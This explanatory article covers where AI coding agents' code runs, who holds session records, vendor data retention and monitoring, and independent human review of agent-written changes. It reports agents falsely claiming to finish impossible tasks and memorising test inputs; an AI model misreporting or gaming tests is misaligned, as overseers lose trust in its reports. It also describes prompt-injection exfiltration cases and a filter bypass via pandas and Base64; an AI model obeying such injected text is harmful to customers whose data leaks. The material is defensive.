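# Running AI-Written Code on the Vendor's Machines: Security, Visibility and Independent Human Review

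## Where AI-written code runs and who can read it

A coding agent is an AI model that works through a programming task in steps. It reads files, writes code, runs it, reads the result and tries again. The code can run on the programmer's own computer, but AI companies now also supply computers for their agents to use. OpenAI launched a cloud version of its coding agent, Codex, in May 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* (2025) introduced a similar service that October as a preview, and it became a regular product in September 2026. The same month, OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) opened the system behind Codex to other companies, which can build their own agents on it and have OpenAI run them.

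Running AI-written code on a vendor's servers keeps a faulty program away from the customer's files, but it can also leave the vendor as the only party able to see all of the work. Here, the vendor is the company that owns the servers, and the customer is the person or organisation that sets the task and is responsible for the resulting software.

### A refund bug, and the parts of an agent

For example, a buyer at a small web shop uses a voucher to get a €40 shirt for €30, returns the shirt, and receives €40. The shop's developer tells an agent that refunds ignore vouchers and asks it to fix this.

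The model only takes in and produces text, so it relies on a second program, the harness, to open files and run commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process in detail. The harness sends the model the developer's request and a list of tools, such as a command line. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to print the file that calculates refunds. The harness carries out the request, adds the output to the conversation and sends the longer conversation back to the model. Fixing the refund bug might take half a dozen rounds, in which the agent prints the file, runs the existing tests, changes a line, writes a new test and runs everything again. The turn ends when the model stops requesting tools and returns a final message, such as "fixed". On a bigger job, the harness may also let the agent hand part of the work to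 a subagent, which is another agent with its own conversation.

An agent that can run commands may run a harmful one by mistake. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), the safety document for the first cloud version of Codex, lists accidental deletion of data and accidental changes to the computer's settings among the mistakes possible on a user's own machine. To limit such damage, the agent's code can run in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that cuts it off from other systems. Sandboxes vary in how much they cut off. The 2025 version of Codex had no internet access while the agent worked, whereas other sandboxes let the agent reach an approved list of sites.

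The session log stores the run's messages, tool calls and results. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* defines it as "the append-only log of everything that happened". "Append-only" means that the software adds entries at the end and doesn't change earlier ones. The log is useful for recovery as well as accountability. If the harness crashes halfway through fixing the refund bug, a new one can read the log and continue from the last entry.

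What the shop gets out of all this is a diff, the list of lines that the change removes and adds. The heart of it might be two lines long:

```diff
- refund = item.list_price
+ refund = item.amount_paid
```

The developer normally puts those lines into a pull request, a proposed change that is checked before it joins the main code, rather than straight into the live shop. On GitHub, which hosts a great many software projects, a pull request gathers the diff, the discussion and the results of automated tests in one place. Its merge status shows missing approvals and anything else that blocks the change, according to GitHub's *Pull requests*.

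Code review happens at this point: someone other than the author reads the diff and asks what could go wrong. A colleague at the shop might remember that the support desk sometimes refunds €10 for a late parcel. With the new line of code, a buyer who received that €10 and then returns a €30 shirt gets another €30, for a total of €40. All the tests pass because nobody wrote one for that case, but the colleague catches the error because they know about the late-parcel refunds.

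### The same bug in four arrangements

In a local run, the harness and the code are both on the developer's laptop. The model usually is not. Codex sends each request over the internet to OpenAI and, as Bolin explains, sends the whole conversation again every time, so that OpenAI's servers need not remember anything in between. By the time the agent edits the refund file, OpenAI has received the contents of that file several times over. (The address is configurable, so a customer with a suitable model of its own could keep even this part at home.)

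Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works in much the same way. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, it saves a transcript of each session on the user's disk, for 30 days by default. It also sends prompts and outputs to Anthropic, where the standard retention period for commercial customers is also 30 days. The local transcript is plain text, so the developer and anyone else who gains access to the disk can read it. Anthropic warns that if a command prints a password, the password ends up in the file.

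The developer can stop a local run at several points. For a folder under version control (a system that keeps earlier versions of every file), OpenAI recommends a setting that lets Codex edit files in the working folder but has it request approval for steps beyond that. An employer can add rules that individual users cannot override. A colleague can still reject the changes later, at the pull request.

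With vendor-hosted execution, the developer opens a web page, picks the shop's code and types the same request. In a Claude Code cloud session, as Anthropic describes it, the service copies the code into an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer on Anthropic's infrastructure, and sets the network limits. The agent edits and tests the code there, and it keeps working if the developer closes the browser tab. It then pushes a branch, a parallel version of the code that leaves the main one untouched. The developer looks at the diff, comments on particular lines if something is wrong, and clicks a button to create the pull request.

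Unlike sessions on a laptop, cloud sessions do not offer Claude Code's manual mode, in which the user approves individual actions. The developer can have the agent propose a plan and wait for approval, or can let it work through to a finished branch, with or without an automatic classifier checking its actions. Human review therefore shifts from individual commands to the plan and the finished diff. For a refund bug that is probably better, since few people learn much from approving forty commands in a row.

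With a self-hosted sandbox, the vendor still runs the harness and the model, but the code runs on a machine the customer chooses. In the version described in Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, the shop keeps a small program called a worker running on its own server. Anthropic puts the refund task in a queue, and the worker picks it up. When the model requests a test run, the worker runs the tests and sends back the output. The shop's files stay on its server, but anything the agent reads is sent to Anthropic as tool output. Anthropic also keeps the transcript until the customer deletes it. OpenAI offers the same arrangement and also keeps the session record. It states that choosing a self-hosted sandbox does not make a customer eligible for zero data retention, the contract term under which a vendor keeps no prompts or outputs after processing them.

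App builders such as Lovable and Replit go furthest the other way. They write a program from a description, run it, and put it online at a web address. Suppose the shop has no developer, and the owner built its software this way. The owner types that refunds come out too high when people use vouchers, waits a minute, tries a return in the preview, sees €30 and presses publish. The owner could probably open the code, but would not know what to look for. This check covers only the cases the owner happens to try, which do not include the buyer with the late parcel.

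| Arrangement | Who runs the code | Who holds the record | Who can stop the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local run | The customer | The customer, in files on the machine; the vendor also keeps prompts and outputs for a while, unless the contract rules that out | The developer, command by command; a reviewer, before the change joins the main code |
| Vendor-hosted execution | The vendor | The vendor; the customer can read and delete it | The developer, by interrupting the run or rejecting the diff; a reviewer; the vendor |
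| Self-hosted sandbox | The customer, on instructions from the vendor's harness | The vendor holds the transcript; the customer holds the files | The developer; a reviewer; whoever operates the customer's worker; the vendor |
| App builder | The vendor, during development and afterwards | The vendor | The user, by not publishing; the vendor |

### Three separate questions

Who runs the code, who holds a readable record and who can stop the change are separate questions, and knowing the answer to one tells you very little about the others. The table is therefore not a ranking from full customer control at the top to none at the bottom.

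Even when code runs on the customer's own laptop, part of its record can be unreadable there. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reported that since early June 2026 Codex has encrypted the instructions that a main agent passes to its subagents. *Multi-Agent V2 Hides What Your Sub-Agents Were Told* (2026) traces this to a June 5 change that leaves the readable field in the local record empty; OpenAI's servers decrypt the instructions. If the agent on the refund bug hands the test-writing to a subagent, the developer who later opens the log finds unreadable text in place of the instruction. The Decoder found that the encryption was compulsory on the two larger GPT-5.6 models and absent on the smallest, and that OpenAI had not explained it. The developer can still review the change itself in the diff, but can't read part of the explanation of how the agent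 arrived at it.

Someone can therefore hold a record without being able to read it. Besides the encrypted subagent instructions, Bolin describes two other cases in Codex. The model's reasoning comes back to the laptop as a readable summary plus an encrypted block. Compaction replaces a long session history with a shorter version that fits what the model can take in, and this version also includes an encrypted item.

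A customer can have plenty to review even when code runs entirely on the vendor's servers. OpenAI says the 2025 cloud version of Codex gave users a diff and a log of the agent's actions before they committed to anything, with links from the agent's claims to the terminal commands behind them. This is the vendor's account of its own product, and it covers what users could check but not how many did.

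Many setups keep some data with the customer and send some to the vendor. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* describes a setup in which the Claude Code program itself runs inside the customer's network, and the code, secrets and finished files stay there. The transcript, including tool results, still goes to Anthropic, which stores it so that the user can resume the session from another device. Tool results can contain source code, so this setup may not suit a company whose code must never leave its network.

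Whether a person can stop a change depends mostly on the rules the customer sets for its own code. A colleague whose approval is required on GitHub can block a change no matter whose machine ran the tests. But if a company merges every pull request automatically once the tests pass, nobody has a chance to object, even if everything runs on the company's own computers. The app builder is an exception because the vendor also supplies the publishing step, so there may be no separate point at which someone else can review the change.

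### Trial runs, production and throwaway code

"Running the code" covers three activities with quite different stakes.

In a trial run during development, the agent runs the refund tests against invented orders to check whether its change works. If the code is wrong, a test fails, and the sandbox can be thrown away afterwards. Most of what vendors call sandboxing protects this stage.

Production hosting means running the finished program for its real users. Here the refund line pays out real money, with access to real orders and a real bank connection, and it does so for months after the agent's sandbox has gone. In the first three arrangements, production is normally a separate system that the customer runs or rents elsewhere. An app builder combines the two. (Vendors also talk about "production agents", by which they mean agents in regular business use. Such an agent may never write a line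 of code that goes into a production program.)

Throwaway code answers one question and is then discarded. Suppose the shop's owner wants to know how many buyers received too much money last year. An agent writes twenty lines that go through the orders, runs them once and reports 212. OpenAI's Agents API has a similar feature called programmatic tool calling, in which the agent writes code to combine and filter the results of several tools, and only the relevant part comes back into the conversation. OpenAI's announcement gives a similar sample task, in which the agent finds out why a service has been failing for the past half hour and saves a report of its findings, with evidence and a recommended remedy.

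Usually nobody reviews throwaway code, because it produces no diff against the main code and so no pull request to prompt a review. Often that is fine. But if the twenty lines skipped orders paid by gift card, the figure of 212 is wrong, and the owner who writes to 212 buyers has acted on code that no one read. The session log may contain the only copy of those lines, so who holds the log matters more for this kind of code than for the refund fix, which the shop keeps in its own files.

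### Four views of the arrangement

Some argue for hosting with the vendor because isolating code, guarding passwords and keeping a harness up to date are specialist tasks that most customers would do worse than the vendor. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) makes this case and treats a home-made harness as overhead for most organisations.

Others want to keep independent human review, meaning a check by someone who didn't write the code and doesn't depend on its author or the vendor for evidence or permission. They point out that a sandbox can contain the damage from a bad trial run, but the refund line does its damage in production.

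A third camp would automate the checking, because agents write code faster than people can read it. Tests, security scanners, mathematical proofs and AI reviewers would check the code, and people would spend their time specifying what it must guarantee, for example that no buyer is refunded more than they paid.

The remaining view is that the customer should keep the sandbox, the log or the whole service, so that it can inspect the work and leave the vendor if it has to. InfoQ (2026) quoted one developer who said that Anthropic's hosted service locks customers in to the vendor's development kit and format.

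## The case for running the code on the vendor's machines

The vendors start from the premise that AI-written code is not necessarily safe to run. A model writes code in response to everything it has read, and strangers may have written some of that text. Suppose the owner of the web shop asks an agent how many buyers received too large a refund. The agent reads the orders, including the delivery notes that buyers typed at the checkout. One buyer's note is an instruction to send the full customer list to an outside address. If the model treats the note as a command, it writes code that sends the list. Security researchers call this a prompt injection.

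NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* recommends, as a general rule, that a company treat a model's code as cautiously as anything a stranger types into its website, because strangers can influence what the model writes.

### Filtering and isolation

One defence is a filter, which inspects the code before it runs and rejects or rewrites the dangerous parts. Another is isolation, which runs the code in a sandbox with very little access to anything outside it. The vendors rely mainly on isolation, and a case NVIDIA describes shows why.

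PandasAI is a library (a package of ready-made code) that turns questions in plain English into Python programs and runs them. It had a filter meant to block dangerous operations. NVIDIA's red team, whose job is to attack the company's own systems, found that libraries the filter trusted had loaded other libraries that it should not have trusted. Pandas, a common library for working with tables, loads `os`, the part of Python that can run any command on the computer, so one of the team's sample attacks reached `os` through pandas. The attack also encoded the command in Base64, which turns readable text into a jumble of letters and digits, so a search for suspicious words would have found nothing.

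Repairing the filter took a long time. An outside researcher reported a first problem in April 2023. NVIDIA reported more in June 2024, and the maintainers released a fix in July. On 20 November they confirmed that the fix stopped the original attack, but five days later NVIDIA sent them a new version of the attack that got past it. The maintainers also added an option to run the code in a sandbox and an AI-based check, which NVIDIA thinks attackers can get around too.

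An attacker can get past a filter by finding one dangerous use of the programming language that the filter's author didn't foresee. Isolation takes less foresight, because code in a sandbox with no network connection can't send out the customer list, however the attacker has written it. NVIDIA still recommends filters as an extra layer of defense because they stop clumsy attacks.

Training a model to ignore injected instructions also leaves gaps. OpenAI reported that the model behind the first cloud version of Codex ignored 98% of the injections in its own test. Some of those injections were as simple as an order to print "HACKED!". Even if real attacks succeeded no more often, an attacker who tried a hundred times would expect about two successes.

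None of this requires the AI vendor to own the sandbox. NVIDIA suggests developers could rent a remote machine from a cloud provider such as Amazon. Hosting with the AI vendor in particular is justified only if the vendor has some further advantage, such as being better at building the isolation or monitoring what happens inside it.

In *Safety and security for code-executing agents*, Matin (2025) drew on his experience building Codex at OpenAI and advised giving the agent its own computer. He called the cloud version of Codex, in which an isolated container produces a pull request, "practically as safe as you can get". He was describing the run itself, and he also warned that a malicious package picked up in the sandbox can end up in the finished change and later run somewhere with far more access. He still wanted a person to review the change. OpenAI has since given each of its always-on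 agents, called dots, its own computer, according to the company's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

### How Anthropic took the agent apart

Managed Agents, a service Anthropic launched in April 2026, runs other companies' agents on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic first put the harness, the sandbox and the session log in one container, a closed-off environment that shares a physical computer with others. This made file edits fast and left fewer connections between components to design, but it caused problems later.

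If the container crashed, the customer lost the session. If a session got stuck, Anthropic's engineers could see only a stream of events from the container, in which a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same. To learn more, an engineer had to open a command line inside the container. Because the container often held customer data, Anthropic says it essentially could not debug these sessions. Anthropic had also built the harness on the assumption that everything the agent worked on was in the same container. A customer whose systems sat on a private network had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run the harness on its own systems.

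The shared container was also a security problem. Code the model wrote ran in the same container as credentials, the passwords and access tokens that open other systems. To steal them, an attacker needed only a prompt injection that got the model to read its own environment. With the stolen tokens, the attacker could start new sessions without the original restrictions and give them tasks.

Anthropic separated the three parts and connected them through a small set of calls. For the refund bug, a harness starts up outside any container, reads the developer's request from the session log and sends it to the model. The model requests the refund file. Reading it requires a computer, so `provision({resources})` sets up a new container with the shop's code in it. The harness then calls `execute(name, input)`, where the name selects a tool and the input might be a command to print the file. The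 result comes back as plain text, so the harness doesn't depend on what sort of machine produced it. As it works, the harness adds entries to the session log with `emitEvent`.

If the container fails during a test, the harness returns an error to the model like any other tool result. If the model retries, `provision` builds a replacement container. If the harness crashes instead, `wake(sessionId)` starts a replacement harness that resumes from the log.

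`getEvents()` retrieves a chosen part of the log. On long jobs, compaction may drop details that turn out to matter. The harness can then retrieve the full entries, such as the few steps before a test first failed, and show them to the model again.

The credentials are no longer kept in the sandbox. While setting up the container, the service uses an access token to copy the shop's repository (its code and the history of changes). It also configures the connection so that the agent can fetch and send code without handling the token. Tokens for other services, such as the shop's helpdesk, are kept in a vault outside the sandbox. To use the helpdesk, the model calls a proxy, a go-between program that takes the right token from the vault and makes the request itself. Neither the model nor the harness receives the token.

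Anthropic considered the more obvious remedy of leaving a token in the sandbox but limiting what it permits. It objected that this relies on a guess about what the model can't do with a limited token, and that models keep getting better. OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, its guidance for customers who run their own sandboxes for its Agents API, combines this remedy with keeping credentials outside the sandbox. It recommends keeping passwords for outside services with a broker, which adds them to approved outgoing requests. One key remains readable inside the sandbox, but it only permits connecting a sandbox to OpenAI.

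Keeping a token out of an agent's reach prevents its theft, but an agent under an attacker's influence can still misuse the access it legitimately has. If the refund agent may send code to the shop's repository, an injected instruction could make it send bad code there even if it never sees a token. Anthropic also describes the repository token as "wired" into the container's own settings for the connection, but does not explain how code in the same container is kept from reading it, which an outside expert would want to check.

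Anthropic reports that the median wait between accepting a task and producing the first piece of a response fell by roughly 60%. The 95th-percentile wait, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by more than 90%. In the old design, every session had to wait for a container and a copy of the code, even if it never used them. Now the model can start responding without waiting for a container. The faster start is a good reason for a customer to like the new design, but Anthropic published no comparable before-and-after figure for safety, such as how often attacks succeed.

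### Two phases in Codex cloud

OpenAI's Codex cloud runs a task in two phases. In the setup phase, a script with full internet access copies the shop's code into a container and downloads the libraries it needs. The model takes control only in the agent phase, and OpenAI's *Agent internet access* states that the connection is then off by default.

The same page gives an example of what this prevents. A developer asks Codex to fix a problem that someone has described on GitHub. The description includes a short script, supposedly to reproduce the fault, and a request to run it. The script sends the latest code change to an outside server. An agent that follows instructions well may run it. With the connection off, the script still runs but can't send the data. Matin concluded more generally that the network rules should block the request even when the model has been fooled into making it.

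An agent with no connection can't look up documentation or install a library that the setup script missed, so customers can turn on internet access. They can restrict it to a list of approved sites and to the types of request that normally fetch data, which would also stop the script in the example. OpenAI supplies a ready-made list of about 70 domains that programmers commonly need. The list includes GitHub and Google, which contain plenty of text written by strangers, so customers who use it give up some of the protection.

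Even with network access off, the agent reads whatever the setup phase brought in. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that injected instructions could still arrive through the customer's own repository or the libraries it depends on. In that case, the network restriction makes it much harder for the agent to send anything out, but the harmful instruction can still affect the code the agent writes.

The agent phase ends with a diff and links from the agent's claims to its terminal commands. OpenAI had reason to want those links because in early testing, when given an extremely hard or impossible task, such as changing code that did not exist, Codex often claimed to have done it. After further training, the agent correctly admitted failure in 85% of artificial test cases, up from 15%. It still failed to do so in the other 15%, so a developer who reads "all tests pass" has good reason to click through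 to the terminal output.

### Misuse spread over many requests

The vendors also argue that they can spot attacks that no single customer would notice. A safety system that checks each request separately and then discards it will miss an attack split into harmless-looking requests. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, OpenAI's Aleah Houze gave the example of a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or what security tools can detect. An honest administrator could ask any of these questions.

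Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists other cases. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Espionage and extortion campaigns can involve many requests that each look ordinary. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation that Anthropic documented in September. It targeted roughly 50 organisations, and an AI agent handed parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

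Some attackers use stolen accounts. A thief with the shop's login might do most of the work late at night and spread the rest over accounts stolen from other companies. The shop would see, at most, strange activity on its own account. A vendor that can compare accounts is much more likely to notice that the activity is linked. The same monitoring may catch an agent that exceeds its instructions without an attacker's involvement, such as one that continues after its user has told it to stop.

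I find no gap in this as an argument for monitoring by the vendor, but it is a weaker argument for hosting.

The vendor's model receives the prompts and tool results even when the code runs on the customer's own laptop, so the vendor can still look for patterns in them if it is allowed to keep them long enough to compare them.

### Thirty days or zero

In the summer of 2026 the two companies gave different answers. From 9 June, Anthropic kept all prompts and outputs of its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5, for 30 days. By default no employee could read them. If an automated system flagged something, a small group of approved reviewers could look, and a log they could not alter recorded each access. The rule applied even to businesses with zero data retention agreements, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that they could not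 opt out. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic called the rule "a decision we believe will be unpopular with customers" but essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

On 19 August OpenAI previewed an alternative, Private Safety Processing. In the design described in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer's prompts and outputs stay in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI's automated systems analyse related interactions together for signs of misuse. If they find any, OpenAI learns the category and severity, while the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI's staff can't read the content unless the customer shares it, perhaps to appeal against a decision. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the content itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

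Anthropic's data retention requirement kept some customers from using its best models. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt them, and that Microsoft restricted their use internally. A business that stores data with one more company may also have to notify its customers and update their contracts.

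With OpenAI's approach, the customer handles the storage and the investigation. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. A bank has a security team that can investigate an alert, but the web shop's only developer may not know what to do with one.

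The disagreement did not last long. On 1 September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system much like OpenAI's, in which the monitored data can be stored in the customer's cloud account and alerts go to the customer's staff. Anthropic charges nothing for it, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storing and moving the data. The system entered public beta in November, and eligible customers got zero data retention on the Fable models in the meantime. OpenAI began rolling out its system on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*.

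"Zero retention" now means that the vendor keeps no copy, although a copy exists and the vendor's software can read it. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw this promise from particular customers for particular models, with written notice. More importantly for hosted agents, the promise does not cover the Agents API. OpenAI keeps that API's abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days and its session data until the customer deletes it. A business that wants OpenAI to run the whole agent therefore has to accept a stored record, whatever terms it has negotiated for direct use of the model.

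It is also unclear how well the new systems can replace the old kind of monitoring. If each customer's data stays in a separate store, connecting an attacker's activity across customers presumably depends on comparing the limited signals that leave those stores. Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and attestation (hardware-signed proof of what software a remote machine is running) could serve both privacy and safety. Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

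### The work a small customer would take on

The vendors' most practical argument is that good isolation takes a lot of work to set up and maintain. OpenAI advises customers who run their own sandboxes to use isolated machines, with separate ones for users who must not share data, and to allow outgoing traffic only to approved addresses. It also advises them to set up a broker for passwords, keep long-lived secrets in a dedicated manager, replace keys regularly and revoke them at once if a leak seems possible. A web shop with one developer will probably do only some of this.

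Even specialists find parts of sandboxing hard. Matin said the documentation for Seatbelt, macOS's built-in sandboxing system, was hard to find. His team used AI models to research existing examples and borrowed heavily from the sandbox in Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. They wrote a separate version for Linux with help from OpenAI's security team. OpenAI published the code, so other developers can reuse it, but someone still has to install the updates.

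The harness also needs upkeep. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish jobs too early as it neared the limit of how much text it could take in, so engineers added a workaround to the harness. The next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, didn't have the problem, so the workaround became useless. A vendor can remove a workaround like this once for everybody, but a small customer with its own harness might never notice it.

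Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) announced a private beta in November that lets larger organisations run the service in their own cloud or on their own premises. The parts a company can run itself include the harness, sandboxes, credentials and session history, but the model stays outside (Pogorelec, 2026, *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment*). This weakens any claim that only the vendor can operate such a system. It also shows the burden of operating one, because the customer has to run the server, the database and the workers where the agents use their tools, as Vonk (2026) explains in *Self-hosted Managed Agents*.

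*What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a report in The New Stack that self-hosting customers have eight hours to act if Anthropic flags a safety risk in the software. A bank with staff on duty all night can probably meet that deadline, but the shop's developer could miss it if the warning came overnight.

A small customer can avoid much of this work without using the AI vendor's sandbox, since general cloud providers also rent out isolated machines and maintain the underlying hardware. The customer would still have to set the network rules and keep passwords out of reach, which a hosted agent service does for them. Customers of such a service depend on the vendor to do both correctly, and any fix or flaw reaches all of them at once.

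## The case for a human reviewer who does not depend on the vendor

With a hosted agent, one company may train the model, run the code it writes, monitor the run and keep the session log. The model can write a bug, the sandbox can leak, the monitoring can miss an attack, and the log can be incomplete. The customer receives the diff and can check it for bugs, but evidence of the other faults is mostly on the vendor's servers, so the vendor may be the only one able to notice them. The vendor also decides what to tell customers, and disclosing a fault can lose it business. Supporters of independent human review conclude that someone who doesn't depend on the vendor should check the work before the customer relies on it.

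The vendor's interests partly match the customer's. A vendor loses customers if its agents keep breaking their software, and OpenAI itself reported that Codex often claimed to have done impossible tasks. But a customer can't know what a vendor has found and not published. No single reviewer can check everything on the list. A colleague who reads pull requests can catch the refund line, but finding the leaking sandbox takes an auditor with access to the vendor's systems.

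The agent's own checks have a similar weakness. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that the agent that writes the code typically also writes the tests, chooses the expected results, interprets the failures and announces that the change is ready. An agent that doesn't know about the shop's late-parcel refunds will leave them out of both its code and its tests. The paper also cites research in which agents passed the tests they could see but failed hidden ones, in some cases because their code had memorised the test inputs.

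### Four kinds of independence

A reviewer can be independent in four ways:

- **Employer:** the vendor doesn't pay the reviewer.
- **Evidence:** the reviewer can establish the facts without taking the vendor's word for them.
- **Tools or model:** the reviewer doesn't rely on the model that wrote the code.
- **Authority:** the change can't go live if the reviewer refuses it.

Suppose a colleague at the web shop reads the refund diff that a hosted agent produced. The shop pays the colleague, so they don't depend on the vendor for their job. They can also block the change if the shop's GitHub settings require their approval, although doing so may be awkward if their boss set the task.

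The colleague reviewing the branch can read the actual code, because it is in the shop's own repository. But the statement that all tests passed and the log that supports it both come from the vendor's sandbox, so the colleague has no independent evidence about the tests until they run them on a machine the vendor doesn't control. A review tool is independent as long as it analyzes the code itself. If it relies on an explanation from the model that wrote the diff, it may repeat the model's mistake.

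### Why a second check may add little

In this invented example, agents make 1,000 changes to the shop's software, and 50 are faulty. An AI reviewer checks every change and misses 40% of the faults, which leaves 20. The shop then adds a second check that, on its own, would also miss 40% of the faults. If the faults it misses are unrelated to those the AI reviewer misses, it misses 40% of the remaining 20, and 8 go live. If it misses nearly the same faults as the AI reviewer, it might miss 90% of the 20, and 18 go live.

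| Added check | Share it misses of the 20 remaining faults | Faults that go live |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 |
| Unrelated blind spots | 40% | 8 |
| Nearly the same blind spots | 90% | 18 |

The poor check can look just as good when the shop tests it alone. If it misses those 18 faults and only 2 of the 30 that the AI reviewer caught, it misses 20 out of 50, or 40%. To find out whether a check is worth adding, the shop has to test it on the faults that the existing check missed.

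*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides data for a rough version of this measurement. It used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, a third of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts, with 150 planted errors. A new session of the same model, which saw only the finished work, found 56 errors. Adding a review by another session of that model raised the total to 64, while adding one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 instead raised it to 85. Of the 94 errors the first review missed, the additional Claude session also missed 91%, and GPT-5.4 missed 69%.

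Shared blind spots probably don't explain the whole difference. The session that found 56 errors was the best of three, so the other session was weaker. Two GPT-5.4 reviews also did nearly as well as the mixed pair, which suggests GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer.

Another company's model may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

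People share blind spots too. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote separate versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Being human therefore doesn't make a reviewer independent. The developer who wrote the refund request may be a poor reviewer of the result, since they may also forget to check for anything they forgot to ask for.

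The colleague has the advantage of knowing something that isn't in the code. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, argues that a reviewer without a statement of what the code should do can only compare the code with itself. In one small experiment, Claude found all five textbook bugs every time. In another, four AI reviewers examined code that broke specialised industry rules, including a medical coding rule against using the external cause of an injury as the main diagnosis. None of the four noticed that violation in any of their five attempts, even though the rule is published. Perhaps only the support desk knows about the web shop's late-parcel refunds.

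This argument is weaker if the shop writes its rules down. When Zietsman accidentally left the industry rules in the descriptions that accompanied the code, the AI reviewer could compare the code with them. Having a model check its own code can also be useful for well-known kinds of fault. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave models 89 samples of their own code that a mathematical tool had proved vulnerable, and they identified 70 when asked to look for security problems. Every sample was vulnerable, so the test couldn't show how often the models raise false alarms.

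### Separation of duties and the payment-card rule

In a well-run accounts department, the clerk who enters an invoice can't also approve the payment. Accountants call this separation of duties. It means that a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice, and that a second person has a chance to catch mistakes. The usual equivalent in software is that programmers can't approve their own changes. GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* says the merge button, which adds a pull request to the main code, was designed in 2008 to stay disabled until another developer approved.

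The payment-card industry has a written rule of this kind. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, covers businesses that handle card data. Version 4.0.1 was still the current version when the council asked for comments on it in June and July 2026, according to its *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026). Requirement 6.2.3 obliges a business to check its custom software for security weaknesses before release. Requirement 6.2.3.1 adds two conditions for manual reviews:

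- The reviewers must be "individuals other than the originating code author" and must know about code review and secure programming.
- Management must review and approve the change before release. The approver can be anyone with formal responsibility for releases who is neither the author nor the reviewer.

A manual review therefore normally involves three people. The web shop's only developer couldn't satisfy the rule alone, but the reviewer can come from outside the company.

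However, Requirement 6.2.3.1 begins with "If manual code reviews are performed", and the standard also accepts automated reviews. A business that uses only automated reviews must meet 6.2.3 but not these two conditions. PCI DSS is a good example of separation of duties, but it doesn't require a person to read the code.

The wording also leaves it unclear whether the author of agent-written code is the agent or the developer who gave it the task. If it is the agent, the developer might count as the reviewer. Treating the developer as the author, which means the business needs another reviewer, is closer to the purpose of the rule because the developer chose the task and wants it finished.

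The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles*, which are advisory, recommend more human involvement. They say that AI systems cannot take on responsibility and so shouldn't give management-level approval. They allow AI to write, test and deploy software, but say a person should oversee the whole process. They also recommend logs that, where possible, allow an audit of the prompts and the AI's reasoning. A customer would struggle to audit the encrypted instructions that Codex passes to its subagents.

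Some programmers who use agents hold a stricter view. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) examined how four of them work. All four kept responsibility for the outcome with the human, and one, Mitchell Hashimoto, asked others never to ship AI-written code "without a thorough manual review".

### What the diff leaves out

A reviewer who sees only the diff can judge whether the new code makes sense, but needs more information to judge whether it is the right change.

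The reviewer needs the task as the developer gave it, including any later corrections. Without the sentence "refunds ignore vouchers", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent did too little or too much. Some of the agent's choices are also hard to spot. Suppose the shop's oldest orders don't record the amount paid, and the agent decides to refund nothing on them. The diff shows an ordinary-looking line of code, with no sign that it involved a decision about money. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) describes this problem and suggests that teams list the choices an agent must not make alone. It adds that writing such a rule in the agent's instruction file doesn't enforce it.

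If a person had written the code, the colleague could ask them why old orders get nothing. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that code review developed around authors who could answer such questions later, whereas nobody is left to ask once an agent's session ends. The run record partly makes up for this because it can show that the agent noticed the missing amounts, tried something else and gave up, or that it did not rerun the tests after its final edit.

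The reviewer also needs the tests themselves, including any that the agent removed or changed, and a way to run the code again. The colleague could then try the late-parcel case and see the wrong amount go out. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), AI reviewers examined code changes that looked right but weren't. Of their 232 rejections, 216 included a demonstration of the fault, such as an input and the wrong output it produced. The developer can check such a demonstration without trusting the reviewer.

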